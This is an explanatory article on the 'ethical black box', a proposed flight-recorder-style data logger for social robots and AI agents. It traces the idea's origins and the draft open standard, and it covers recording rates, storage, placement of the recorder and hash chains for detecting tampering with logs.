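# The ethical black box: flight-recorder-style loggers for robots and AI agents

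## What an ethical black box is and where the idea came from

An ethical black box (EBB) is a data recorder for robots, like the flight data recorder in an airliner. It keeps a timestamped log of what the robot sensed, decided and did, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident or a near miss. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a professor of human-centred computing at Oxford, proposed the device in 2017. Their proposal covered robots and autonomous systems in general, but most of the later work is about social robots, which interact with people in homes, hospitals, schools or streets.

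The standard illustration is a fictional care robot. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes an elderly woman living at home with a robot that fetches her drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and calls for help if she falls or stops moving. One afternoon a neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor. The robot has raised no alarm, and the paramedics see it wandering about, apparently aimlessly. In an earlier version of the story, in *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* (Winfield, 2019), she also has bruises on her legs consistent with the robot running into them.

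If this robot kept no log, an investigator could still photograph the flat, examine the robot and interview everyone involved. The bruises would suggest a collision, but they would not show whether the robot knocked the woman over or bumped into her after she fell. The robot's wandering might have been a failed search for her, the result of a broken sensor, or its normal afternoon behaviour. For any more information, the family would depend on the goodwill of the manufacturer, which may have no data either. In the full version of the story, the robot does have a log, and the investigator learns from it that the robot had been losing its connection to the home's central hub around the time of the fall, which none of the witnesses had mentioned.

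### The 2017 proposal

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, propose that robots should continuously record their sensor data and relevant internal status. The fullest definition is in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system for "securely recording date- and time-stamped operational data from a social robot". The system can be a physical device or software. "Operational data" covers sensor readings, commands to the actuators (the motors and other parts through which a robot acts on the world) and the decisions in between, ideally with the reasons for them. The recorder receives data from the robot but cannot affect the robot's operation.

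Proponents call the recorder "ethical" because they think it irresponsible to deploy a social robot without one; the recorder itself does no ethical reasoning. It is meant to make a robot's behaviour easier to follow, although "black box" in AI usually means a system whose workings nobody can follow. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), an early paper, links the recorder directly to machine ethics by treating the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor" as crucial. The governor weighs the consequences of possible actions against ethical rules. Few robots have such a component, and the recorder works without one. The paper leaves open what data to record, how often, over how long a window and how to protect privacy.

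According to the 2017 proposal, a recorder is critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident, which is essential to establishing who is accountable. The proposal's other argument is that robots are unlikely to win public trust without the transparency a recorder provides.

Proponents of the ethical black box have made stronger and weaker claims about how much a log helps in finding out what happened. Winfield told The Guardian in 2017 that this would be "more or less impossible" without one, a remark repeated in Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an “Ethical Black Box”*. A year later, Winfield and Jirotka (2018) wrote in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence systems* that a recorder would greatly facilitate the discovery, "although not guarantee" it. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because people were working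 out the causes of factory robot accidents decades before anyone proposed an ethical black box. But a factory arm mostly repeats a programmed movement near trained staff. A care robot acts on sensor readings that are gone a moment later, often with one frail person as the only witness, so the case for needing a log looks much stronger there.

The proposal to use one log for both learning and accountability fits the aviation model less well, because aviation takes care to keep the two separate. Winfield and colleagues explain that air accident investigators work to prevent the next accident, and that the rules bar anyone from using what they collect to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Safety teams in airlines and hospitals also usually keep their work separate from discipline so that staff will speak openly.

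### Whether a recorder would earn trust

The claim about trust is a conjecture, supported mainly by an analogy. Winfield and Jirotka argue that people trust airliners partly because they know that the industry has strict certification and an outstanding safety record, and that a thorough, public investigation follows when something goes wrong. Airliners have all of these together, so the analogy cannot show how much of the trust is due to the recorder. In bidt's *Responsible robotics*, Jirotka says that air accident investigations do not rely on the flight recorder alone, and that people have to perceive them as impartial.

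The nearest thing to a test is a 2022 survey of 317 people in the UK about self-driving cars. It is reported in *I can do anything with my AV data* (Pattinson, Ten Holter and colleagues, 2024), by a team that includes Jirotka. Of those surveyed, 86% agreed that trust in such cars depends on being able to determine the cause of an incident, but only 50% agreed that recording devices would increase trust. 70% saw a potential threat to privacy, and 81% saw a new target for cyber attacks. These are opinions about an imagined product from a small sample, so they are weak evidence of how people would react after a real accident.

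Experiments on whether transparency increases people's trust in robots have had mixed results. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* found that people trusted a robot more when its behaviour was more explainable. *Trust in the Danger Zone* found that transparency about the basis for a security robot's threat evaluations had only minor effects on trust. Both studies dealt with what people learn from a robot as it works. The user of a robot with an ethical black box may never see the log, which matters only after something has gone wrong, and then mostly through an investigator's report. A direct test of whether the recorder affects trust would compare people's trust after an accident with and without one, and neither study did this.

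Familiarity may do more to build trust. Winfield and Jirotka cite a 2014 European survey, conducted three years before their proposal, in which 82% of people with experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 60% of those without. But a positive view is not quite the same as trust, and people who like robots are presumably more likely to seek them out.

### The recorders it copies

The aviation model goes back to the Australian researcher David Warren. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Black box invented*, he had the idea in 1954 for a device that would record flight data and the voices and other sounds in the cockpit just before a crash. His prototype drew little interest in Australia but was met with enthusiasm abroad. Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958. In 1960, a crash in Park Slope, New York, killed 134 people. Smithsonian Magazine's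 *On This Day, The Black Box Proved Its Worth* describes it as the first crash whose cause investigators determined using a black box.

Early flight data recorders stored little more than the time, navigation data, the positions of the control surfaces and the pilots' control inputs. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including the state of components and autopilot settings. A recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data in circular storage, which overwrites the oldest data when it is full. Following this design, the ethical black box uses circular storage, time stamps and, where it is a physical device, a rugged casing.

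Road vehicles have a more limited recorder, called an event data recorder, which may keep as little as 30 seconds of data. Under the United Nations rules that Pattinson and colleagues summarise, it saves data only when triggered by an event such as an airbag firing or a sudden change in velocity of more than 8 km/h. It does not store audio, video, location, or the date and time of the event. Such a recorder would have been of little use in the care robot story, because the robot failed to act over a stretch of time and there may have been no jolt to trigger a recording. This is a good reason for an ethical black box to record continuously, as aircraft recorders do.

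Continuous recording is harder for a robot because cameras and similar sensors produce so much data. A note in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* cites a report that Google's self-driving car gathered nearly one gigabyte every second. At that rate, 17 hours would fill about 60 terabytes. An ethical black box therefore has to sample and compress what the robot senses, so an investigator will never have all the data the robot had.

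The idea of a black box for software was not new either. The 2017 paper cites Sebastian Elbaum and John Munson, who in 2000 proposed a "software black box" for analysing failures, and FlashBox, a 2009 system for logging unpredictable events in embedded computers, the small computers inside other machines. Engineers have long kept logs to debug their own products. Winfield and Jirotka extended the idea to investigators who did not build the robot and need a record that does not depend on its maker.

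The 2017 paper also cites the fatal crash of a Tesla in Florida in May 2016, in which the car collided with a lorry while operating with automated control systems. The car had a data logger, but it was proprietary. Winfield and colleagues note that investigators of such crashes have needed the manufacturer to explain the autopilot and give them access to essential data. The case is therefore a stronger argument for a recorder that someone other than the maker can read than for recording more data. By 2019 Winfield was calling for the law to require a standard device in all robots, "and some AIs".

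### How likely accidents are

Winfield and colleagues expect accidents to be much more common with social robots than with industrial ones. An industrial robot usually works behind a safety cage, in a space laid out for it, and its operators are trained and follow strict protocols. A social robot moves around near people in messy rooms that keep changing. Its users may be children or frail adults, with little more preparation than they would get for a vacuum cleaner.

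The paper also argues that social robots can do more kinds of harm. A user may come to believe that the robot cares for her, rely on it too much, or lose some privacy or dignity. Counting these harms as accidents accounts for part of the predicted increase. The argument that robots cause more accidents when they are close to people has firmer support, from factories. A Finnish study of 25 severe accidents between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal, found that in most cases the robot moved unexpectedly against a worker who was inside its working area. Only about a fifth of the accidents happened during undisturbed automatic operation. Social robots are among people all the time, as the workers in most of these accidents were among robots.

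The statistics are too limited to turn this into a rate. Even for industrial robots, of which more than 2.4 million were in use when Winfield and colleagues wrote in 2020, the counts of deaths disagree, though deaths ought to be the easiest thing to count. A search of the US workplace safety regulator's accident list for the word "robot" found 43 accidents since 1984, 29 of them fatal. The US institute for occupational safety research found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, about twice as many in a shorter period.

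Surgical robots are better documented. Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013 include 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries in more than 1.75 million procedures, or about one reported death per 12,000 procedures. Excluding self-driving cars, the 2020 paper gives only one case of injury by a robot that shares public or domestic space with people. A security robot bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall, and the authors knew of it only because the national press had reported it.

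Nobody can check the forecast until someone starts collecting reports. Winfield wants those reports to include near misses, as they do in aviation, where he sees good evidence that reporting them improves safety. The case for a recorder requires only that some accidents will be serious and hard to explain afterwards, which is much more likely than accidents being frequent. Airliners all carry a recorder, even though they rarely crash.

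### RoboTIPS

The proposal became a research project in March 2019, when the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded a five-year fellowship for Jirotka, with Winfield as co-investigator. The project, RoboTIPS, aimed to build model recorders in hardware and software, publish the designs for others to use, and test them in staged accidents with real robots and human volunteers. It produced the 2022 draft standard, and its news pages (RoboTIPS, 2025) describe mock investigations involving a care robot in Bristol in 2022 and a toy robot dog in Oxford in 2023. In describing its aims on the project's website, the team is more cautious than the 2017 paper about what the recorder can do. They saw it as a key part of a process of reconciliation that would keep a single accident from turning people against social robots altogether, and did not expect it to supply the "answer"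 to what went wrong.

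## What is recorded: the draft open standard

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* called for an industry standard for the ethical black box, with procedures for certifying, fitting and maintaining it. The most detailed attempt at one so far is draft 0.1 of an open standard, which Winfield, Anouk van Maris, Pericle Salvini and Jirotka published in May 2022 as an annex to their paper on recorders for social robots. The draft covers only the data and their format.

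The draft grew out of a general recorder module that Winfield began writing in Python in early 2021 and meant to be adaptable to any robot. He explains in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) that each robot's specification would begin with its type, version and serial number, then list the data to log, using keywords from a standard menu. His example, for a small two-wheeled research robot called the e-puck, listed two motors, eight infrared sensors, a battery level and a decision code. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 3* (2021) describes his first test, on a simulated e-puck that followed a black line and steered around a potted plant. The recorder requested data once a second, and each reply contained 16 numbers in 64 bytes. The test already used several of the draft's field labels, such as botT for the robot's time and irSe for the infrared sensors.

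### The three kinds of record

A log in the draft's format is a series of text records: one "meta data" record, one "data data" record and any number of robot data records. The meta data record identifies the robot and who is responsible for it. The data data record describes the log itself and has fields labelled for the number of records and their start and end dates and times. The robot data records contain what the robot sensed, did and decided, and make up nearly all of the log.

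Robot data records go into circular storage. Once the memory is full, the oldest record can be anywhere in it, right after the newest, so it is useful to store the log's start and end positions separately.

Every record has the same layout. It starts with a two-letter label, followed by a field called recS that gives the number of fields and characters in the record, then the recorder's date and time, and then the contents. The last field is a checksum, a short code computed from the rest of the record, which will almost certainly stop matching if a memory fault changes a character. The checksum does not protect against deliberate changes, because anyone who edits a record can compute a new one. A typed command takes about 100 characters and a camera image can take more than 600,000, so a program needs the character count to find where the next record starts.

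### What a robot record can contain

The draft includes a worked example of timing with 17 robot records. All of them contain the record's size, the recorder's date and time, the robot's own time and a checksum, but their other contents vary. The draft has fields for motor commands, actual motor positions, touch, infrared and line-following sensors, the battery and the Wi-Fi connection. Other fields hold sound clips, camera images, text commands, and the robot's replies and decisions. The draft marks the Wi-Fi field as optional, along with sysX, a field that manufacturers can define themselves. None of the 17 records contains a decision, although logging decisions is a large part of the case for an ethical black box.

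The robot and the recorder have separate clocks, and each record includes the time from both. A robot's clock may be wrong, or may only count the seconds since someone switched it on. An investigator can use the recorder's clock to match the log with outside evidence, such as the time of an emergency call, and the robot's clock to follow the order of events inside the robot. If the recorder's time advances while the robot's time doesn't, the robot's software has probably frozen. The example times have no time zone. Unless the recorder uses universal time, a log that runs through the night when the clocks go back will contain the same hour twice.

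Some fields are most useful when compared with each other. A difference between a motor's commanded and actual positions can reveal a jammed wheel, or an arm that someone is holding. For spoken commands, the text field contains the output of the robot's speech recognition, which may differ from what the person said. If a woman on the floor called "help" and the software transcribed it as "hello", the text alone would mislead an investigator, but a sound clip from the same moment would reveal the error.

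Surprisingly, the draft has no field for the robot's position, so a manufacturer who wanted one would have to define it. In the story of the care robot, an investigator would want to know early on where the robot was when the woman fell. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a black box for robots that move beds and trolleys around a hospital, and uses position and orientation as its example of a logged item. The black box uses a configuration file instead of fixed fields, so it suits almost any robot. The file lists each source of data, the names and types of its variables, and the maximum frequency at which to log them. The draft's fixed labels could let one program read every manufacturer's logs, but they leave out whatever the drafters did not think of.

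### Reading the example record

The draft also has an example of a complete robot record, from a simple wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| recS | 017:00000nnn | 17 fields, with a placeholder for the number of characters |
| ebbD | 2022:04:20 | Recorder's date, 20 April 2022 |
| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | Recorder's time, to the millisecond |
| batL | 255 | Battery level, probably full |
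| actV | 001:-175.54 | Angle of the left wheel |
| actV | 002:102.09 | Angle of the right wheel |
| irSe (sensors 1 to 5, and 8) | 0.05 | Probably nothing close by |
| irSe (sensor 6) | 0.23 | Something close by |
| irSe (sensor 7) | 0.15 | Something close by |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Decision code and reason |
| wifi | 1:255 | Connected, good signal |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum |

A comment printed next to the decision explains that the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right, but little of this is in the record itself. The draft leaves the meaning of decision codes to the manufacturer or operator, so an investigator needs their list to learn that 0020 is a left turn. The investigator also needs a drawing of the robot to see that sensors 6 and 7 face right. The wheel angles give the wheels' positions at one instant, so the investigator would have to compare them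 with the previous record to detect a turn. Even that may fail if the angle resets to zero after each full rotation, because a wheel 20 centimetres across turns about one and a half times while the robot travels a metre.

A common format would therefore save investigators from decoding a proprietary file, but they would still depend on the manufacturer to explain what the log contains. Investigators of the Tesla crashes had the same problem. Requiring the manufacturer to deposit the code list and a sensor diagram with the log would solve much of this problem with little effort.

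### How often to record

Winfield and his co-authors suggest a default of one record every 2 seconds for motors and short-range sensors. Camera images could be less frequent, perhaps one every 10 seconds, especially if the robot moves slowly. The recorder logs user commands and any replies when they occur. In the worked example, it saves motor and sensor values at every even second, saves pictures at 25, 35 and 45 seconds past the minute, and logs the command "Halt" at 27.1 seconds.

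A record every 2 seconds would clearly show that the care robot wandered about for some time and kept losing its connection to the hub. Collisions are much harder to catch. At 0.5 metres per second, a slow walking pace, a robot travels a metre between motor records and five metres between pictures. It could bump into someone, stop and back away without any record of the contact. If the recorder reads a touch sensor every 2 seconds, it has only a one in four chance of catching a half-second press. So the log might well fail to show whether the robot knocked the woman over or ran into her after she fell, the question raised by the bruises on her legs.

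The interval looks even longer for robots with arms. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026), a design for collecting robot data for machine learning, has a reference robot whose arm exchanges data with its controller 1,000 times a second and whose hand joints do so 333 times a second. The arm would make 2,000 exchanges between two records at the draft's default rate.

The 2-second interval is only a default, and the format allows much higher rates because its time stamps are precise to the millisecond. Another remedy would be to record a sensor whenever its value changes, as the draft already does with commands. The hospital recorder of Mitrevski and colleagues works partly this way, with filters that can ignore a reading too close to the previous one, which leaves more room to record larger changes.

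### How much storage it takes

Each camera image in the worked example is 307,200 bytes. The draft writes images as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters per byte, so each image takes 614,400 characters. At one image every 10 seconds, this comes to about 5.3 gigabytes a day. Saving the bytes directly would halve that figure, and Base64, the text encoding used for email attachments, would reduce it to about 3.5 gigabytes.

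The true figure is probably lower for a camera of this kind. A 640 by 480 image has exactly 307,200 pixels, so that number looks like the size of an uncompressed greyscale image with one byte per pixel. The draft specifies JPEG files, which are compressed and usually much smaller.

The example sensor record from the wheeled robot has about 250 characters. Recording one every 2 seconds produces 43,200 records a day, or about 11 megabytes, roughly a five-hundredth of what the pictures need. Ten records a second would still take only about 220 megabytes a day, and the robot would move 5 centimetres between records instead of a metre. Even 1,000 a second would take about 22 gigabytes a day, which fits on a cheap memory card. Saving storage is therefore a poor reason for the 2-second default, at least on a simple robot, though limiting the load on the robot's processor or wireless link might be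 a better one.

The suggested timing includes no rate for sound, which would need much more space. Continuous recording at 16,000 two-byte samples a second, enough for speech, would take about 5.5 gigabytes a day in hexadecimal, slightly more than the pictures.

The amount of memory determines how far back an investigator can look. With pictures and sensor records at the default rates, a 64-gigabyte card would hold about 12 days before the recorder began to overwrite it. That is much longer than the 17 to 25 hours a flight recorder holds, and is ample for an accident discovered the same day. But some of the harms that worry proponents, such as a user slowly coming to rely on a robot too much, may develop over months, and the recorder would have overwritten the earliest records by the time anyone noticed.

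Robotics researchers often record far more than the draft would. The sensor package in *Boxi* (2025) produces about 25 gigabytes in 10 minutes, nearly 700 times the draft's rate for pictures. In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), the developers want ideally lossless sensor recordings, the states of the robot's behaviour and controllers, and software to scroll back and forth through a run. A record every 2 seconds would not give them this, so they would presumably keep their own logs as well. That weakens the argument that a standard recorder would pay for itself by helping developers debug their robots.

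### Errors in the draft

Draft 0.1 is too unclear in several places for one programmer to write the logs and another to read them without consulting each other. The clearest case is the checksum, which is given as 4 characters in one place, 8 hexadecimal characters in another, and a 64-bit hash in a third. Eight hexadecimal characters hold 32 bits, and a 64-bit hash needs 16 of them. A program built for one length would reject intact records written with another.

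The draft's example record lacks the robot's time, a required field. Its field count of 17 matches the number of fields present, so the record would pass as complete. Some values also break the draft's rules. Infrared readings should have a two-digit sensor number and a whole number from 0 to 999, but the example has entries like "001:0.05". Wi-Fi strength should range from 00 to 99, but the example gives 255.

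The timing example contains an error that could mislead an investigator if it occurred in a real log. The command "Run" appears between records from 38 and 40 seconds past the minute, but its time stamp is 27.1 seconds, the same as that of "Halt". Anyone who sorted the log by time would conclude that the user had told the robot to halt and run at the same time.

These are ordinary mistakes for a first draft, and most would take minutes to fix. A reference program that wrote and checked records would have caught nearly all of them. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) report a different kind of gap from the trial of an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body: a record full of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. They recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that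 the robot is on and working.

### Why an open standard

Winfield's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022) gives four reasons for having a standard. It would help investigators, and it would give designers and operators data for debugging and improving their robots. It could also support a function that lets a robot explain, when a user asks, why it just did something. People could also share recorder designs and adapt them to different robots, which might encourage companies to sell general-purpose recorders.

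The benefit to investigators seems the strongest of these. A manufacturer can use a private log in any format to debug a robot and to build an explanation function. A shared format is much more useful to an outside investigator who examines robots from many makers, and to a company that wants to sell one recorder for all of them.

Winfield argues for an open standard using criteria from Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition. Anyone can read and implement an open standard without paying a royalty, and the organisation that runs it does not favour one company's product over another's. People may also extend it or implement only part of it. These terms suit a recorder meant to reduce dependence on the manufacturer. Allowing partial implementation is riskier here, though, because a company could leave out the fields that might embarrass it. A regulator or buyer would have to specify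 a minimum set of fields.

Winfield modelled the draft standard on the Requests for Comments, the documents that specify internet protocols such as those for email. Many of these began as drafts for others to criticise and revise. He described draft 0.1 as incomplete, invited comments and promised further versions.

### What became of the draft

The team wanted the recorder to become standard in robots of all makes and applications, according to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2022). The team also took the standard to policymakers early on. The Responsible Technology Institute at Oxford reports that a parliamentary group on data analytics held a round table with the project, where robotics experts and policymakers heard about the standard and could suggest improvements.

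There is no public sign of a second draft. The project's page of *publications and useful links* includes papers up to 2025 but only draft 0.1 of the standard. The latest post on Winfield's blog, *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI* (2025), mentions a presentation on accident investigation but no new draft, and the RoboTIPS news, which runs to March 2025, doesn't mention one either. The project's funding ended in February 2024, which is probably part of the reason. IEEE 7001, a more general transparency standard that Winfield also worked on, was published.

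Winfield said in 2021 that the team intended to publish the specification and a fully tested model recorder as open source. He printed parts of the program in his posts, including the whole function that fetches data from the simulated e-puck, but no finished library appears in the project's publications or news. The hospital recorder's software, by contrast, is available on GitHub.

Even the team's own later work gives little evidence that the format was in use. In the 2024 exoskeleton trial, the recorder saved 12 values once a second in a CSV file, a plain table. The paper cites the draft but does not mention its record format. A CSV file was a sensible choice for a single trial with one device, but using the draft's format would have given the team a chance to find the errors in it. The investigators also had trouble interpreting the data and asked for software to plot and replay them.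 Such software is much more worth writing if every recorder produces the same kind of file.

No manufacturer is known to have adopted the draft either. An Oxford project to log and analyse conversations between people and robots builds on the idea of the recorder, but Jirotka is one of the project's researchers, according to the Responsible Technology Institute. There is still a need for a common way to record what robots do. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots*, a preprint from August 2026, specifies a new component to produce evidence of how a robot behaved. The work was prompted by European rules that attach legal consequences to the absence of such evidence.

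## Attaching the recorder and protecting its record

Winfield and colleagues specify the contents of a record in detail, but their only firm rule about connecting the recorder to the robot is that data must flow one way, from the robot to the recorder.

### One-way data flow

The recorder is kept passive mainly for safety. If it could delay or send commands to the robot's controller (the program that turns sensor readings into movements), the robot could fail in new ways, and anyone who updated the recorder's software would have to test the whole robot again. Passivity also helps investigators, who would otherwise have to rule out the recorder as a cause of the accident before relying on its log.

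The rule gets in the way of the draft's hoped-for explanation function. The draft notes that a robot would break the rule if it consulted its own log to answer a user. A manufacturer could get around this by running the explanation program on a copy of the log, perhaps on the user's phone, with no connection back to the controller.

Some developers break the rule on purpose. Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software that lets a robot's parts exchange messages. In a 2026 thread on the ROS forum, *The accountability gap in ROS2*, one developer describes Sentinel Ledger, a recorder placed between the program that requests a movement and the motors. It records each command before forwarding it, and a gate beside the motors blocks any command that arrives without a valid record. The developer concedes that one unrecorded command could still get through before the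 gap in the record shows.

The drawback of this design is that a failed recorder stops the machine. That is acceptable for a conveyor belt, which is what the developer has simulated. But a robot helping a frail person out of a chair could do harm by stopping halfway, so for social robots an occasional missing record seems the lesser risk.

### Winfield's Python module

A February 2021 Robohub post outlines Winfield's software. A general part stamps and saves the records of any robot, and a programmer must write two other parts for each robot model. One of those two is a Python dictionary, a data structure that pairs names with values. For the e-puck, the dictionary pairs "motors" with a list of two zeros, one for each motor, and "irSensors" with a list of eight zeros. The dictionary specifies what to log and also holds the data, because the program replaces the zeros with the latest readings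 before saving each record.

The other custom part is a function called getRobotData, which fetches those readings. In the version for the simulated e-puck, from Winfield's next Robohub post, it works as follows:

1. It opens a network connection (a TCP/IP socket) to the robot.
2. It sends a dummy packet of three numbers, which prompts the robot to reply.
3. It waits for the reply and gives up if nothing arrives for a tenth of a second.
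4. It unpacks the reply, rounds the numbers, converts the wheel angles to degrees and puts everything in the dictionary.
5. It closes the connection and returns a code: 0 for success, 1 if it could not connect, 2 if the connection failed and 3 if the data had the wrong length.

The dummy packet this recorder sends to the robot cannot steer it, but the robot's computer has to spend a little time answering. In a stricter design, the robot would send its data unprompted over a one-way link, so even someone who had taken over the recorder could not use it to reach the controller.

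Logging the result codes would show when the robot stopped responding, but the function does not save them. When a request fails, the function also leaves the old readings in the dictionary. Unless the rest of the program checks the code, the program will save those readings again with a new timestamp, and a crashed robot will appear to be standing still.

The function can also stall. The tenth-of-a-second limit applies only once the connection is open, so if the robot had dropped off the network, trying to connect could hold up the recorder for seconds or even minutes. None of this matters much in a demonstration, but a finished recorder would have to handle it, because the care robot in the story had this kind of connection trouble.

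By May 2022 the team had also built and tested a recorder for the MIRO, an animal-like companion robot, according to Robohub.

### Where the recorder runs

The draft allows the recorder to be a module inside the robot's control system, a separate program connected over a network, or a hardware unit attached to the robot. Winfield expects a built-in module to receive ROS messages or read the controller's memory directly. An external program, running on a local server or in the cloud, would probably make network requests like those in his test.

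These arrangements fail in different ways:

| Recorder | Robot loses power | Controller crashes | Wireless connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module inside the controller | Stops, and may lose its latest records | Probably stops too | Keeps recording |
| Program on another computer | Keeps running and can log the silence | Keeps running and can log the silence | Receives nothing until the connection returns |
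| Hardware unit on the robot, with its own battery | Keeps running and can log the power loss | Keeps running and can log the silence | Keeps recording |

In the care robot story told by Winfield and colleagues, the log includes both the lost connections to the hub and the robot's spoken requests for help with them. A cloud recorder that depended on the same hub would have had gaps around the time of the fall, so this one was presumably on the robot. An external recorder's copy, however, survives if someone steals, resets or destroys the robot.

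The hardware unit looks best overall, although the draft leaves its specification out of scope. For a care robot moving at walking pace, a small battery and a separate memory would probably be more useful than the rugged casing of an aircraft recorder, because a flat battery, a spilled drink or a factory reset is more likely to threaten the log than a violent crash.

### Recording on ROS robots

Much of the work of recording is already done on a ROS robot, because its programs share data over named channels, called topics, that a recorder can subscribe to. The program that runs the laser scanner, for example, publishes its readings on a topic, and any program that needs them subscribes to it. The standard recording tool, rosbag2, saves the messages from chosen topics and, according to ROS Index, can pick up a topic that appears after recording has begun. Rosbag2's default file format became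 MCAP in January 2023, according to the ROS changelog. *Rosbag2_storage_mcap is ready for testing* explains that an MCAP file includes the definitions of its messages, so an investigator can decode them without the robot's own software.

Such a log can be far more detailed than the one in the draft standard. In *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) recorded a simulated hospital robot that produced about 26 camera images, 47 laser scans and 93 position estimates a second. Developers can replay the run from such a recording. But the camera alone produced about 95 gigabytes an hour, which would fill a 64-gigabyte card in 40 minutes. The log is also much better at showing what the robot did than why it did it.

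Rosbag2 was not designed as an accident recorder, and some of its settings favor speed over protecting the data. One preset for robots with limited computing power calculates no checksums and writes no index, according to ROS Index. Recording is most likely to be interrupted during an accident, and Foxglove's *MCAP as the ROS 2 Default Bag Format* points out that an interruption risked corrupting data in the previous default format, SQLite3, because it typically ran in a fast mode.

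Rosbag2 can also affect the system it records. In ROS 2, the current version, the publishing program normally sends a separate copy of each message to every subscriber, including the recorder. *ros2probe* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a gigabit network link carrying about 830 megabits a second of the kind of sensor data a self-driving car produces. The sender was on one laptop, and the receiver and recorder were on another. The receiving program lost no messages without a recorder, but lost 75.5% of them when rosbag2 recorded everything. With lighter loads under the same settings, it lost none. A small robot with a single computer would not send these copies over a network, though the recorder would still use processor time and memory.

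More important for investigations, they found that rosbag2 can record messages that the receiving program never gets. When they made the link drop about 10% of messages at random, rosbag2 and the program lost roughly the same number, but rosbag2 missed only 9% of the messages that the program missed. An investigator could therefore find a laser scan of an obstacle in the log and wrongly conclude that the controller had received it.

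The team's own tool copies messages as they reach the receiving computer's network interface, and its losses matched the program's exactly. It needs unencrypted messages, so a manufacturer who encrypted the robot's internal traffic for security could not use it in this form.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The draft's checksum does not stop a forger, who can recompute it. The usual remedy is a chain of cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a chain, the recorder computes each hash from the new record and the previous hash.

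Suppose a care robot's log contains three records. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Original hash | Hash after someone edits record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:02:10, hub connected | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. 14:02:12, hub connection lost | 2b90 | 91d3 |
| 3. 14:02:14, moving to kitchen | e45a | 0f68 |

After an accident, someone at the company that runs the robot changes record 2 to "hub connected". The hash of the edited record is 91d3, which does not match the 2b90 in the log. If the forger replaces 2b90 with 91d3, record 3's hash no longer matches, because the recorder computed it from 2b90. The forger can recompute that hash too, and then the whole log is consistent again.

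But the log now ends in 0f68 instead of e45a. Anyone outside the company who received e45a before the edit can prove that the log has changed. If nobody outside received it, the forgery is undetectable. The same is true of cutting off the end of a log, because the first two records still form a valid chain without record 3.

The method still works with circular storage if each record also includes the previous record's hash. After the recorder overwrites record 1, an investigator can start with its hash, 7c1e, which is stored in record 2, and check the records from record 2 onward.

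### Who should hold the latest hash

The outside copy is needed because the people best placed to alter a log are often those with most to lose from it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper about logs for AI agents, points out that a logging service that depends on users trusting its operator is no help when the operator is a party to the dispute. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares this with aviation, where the crew neither build nor seal the flight recorder and an independent investigator opens it. A log kept by the operator's own software is more like the crew's logbook, which may be accurate but depends on their word. For a robot, the manufacturer may be under suspicion as well, so neither it nor the operator should hold the only copy of the latest hash.

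A regulator, an insurer or a public time-stamping service could hold the hashes instead. A blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers copy and none can alter alone, could also hold them. Sending them out reveals very little about what happened in someone's home, because the record itself stays on the robot.

An outside copy protects only the records made before it. If the robot sends a hash once a minute, its owner could still rewrite up to a minute of records from just before the accident, probably the most important ones. A lost connection lengthens this unprotected period. The care robot was offline on and off around the time of the fall, so it might have been unable to send a hash then.

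A secret key can narrow this gap. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) summarises a scheme that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published in 1999, in which the recorder uses a new key for each entry. If it derives each key from the last and erases the old one, someone who later takes over the recorder cannot forge earlier entries. But the owner must not have the starting key, so someone else would have to install it in a part of the recorder that the owner cannot read.

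The date of the outside copy also matters, because a forger who has rewritten the whole chain can get a new receipt from a time-stamping service. Developers in the ROS forum thread therefore check how soon the receipt was issued after the records were made.

### Robot recorders that use hash chains

The best-known early design is *Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019), which extends rosbag2 so that every message on a topic enters a hash chain. The recorder publishes some of the hashes to a blockchain run by a known set of participants. It works in a protected area of the computer, and both it and the robot have to sign what they publish, so a forger would need to control both. After a brief power failure, the recorder can continue from the last hash it saved. *Robotchain* (2019) proposed a blockchain ledger for the actions of factory robots.

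The TurtleBot3, a small research robot, has 20 topics that produce about 1,000 messages and 1.4 megabytes a second. Publishing every hash would take an estimated 400 kilobits a second, and publishing one per topic per second would take about 110, or 1% of the robot's data rate. Publishing fewer hashes still protects every message before the latest published hash, but makes it harder to tell which message someone altered. In tests on a computer, the recorder lost about as many messages as ordinary rosbag2 until the load was too much for one processor core.

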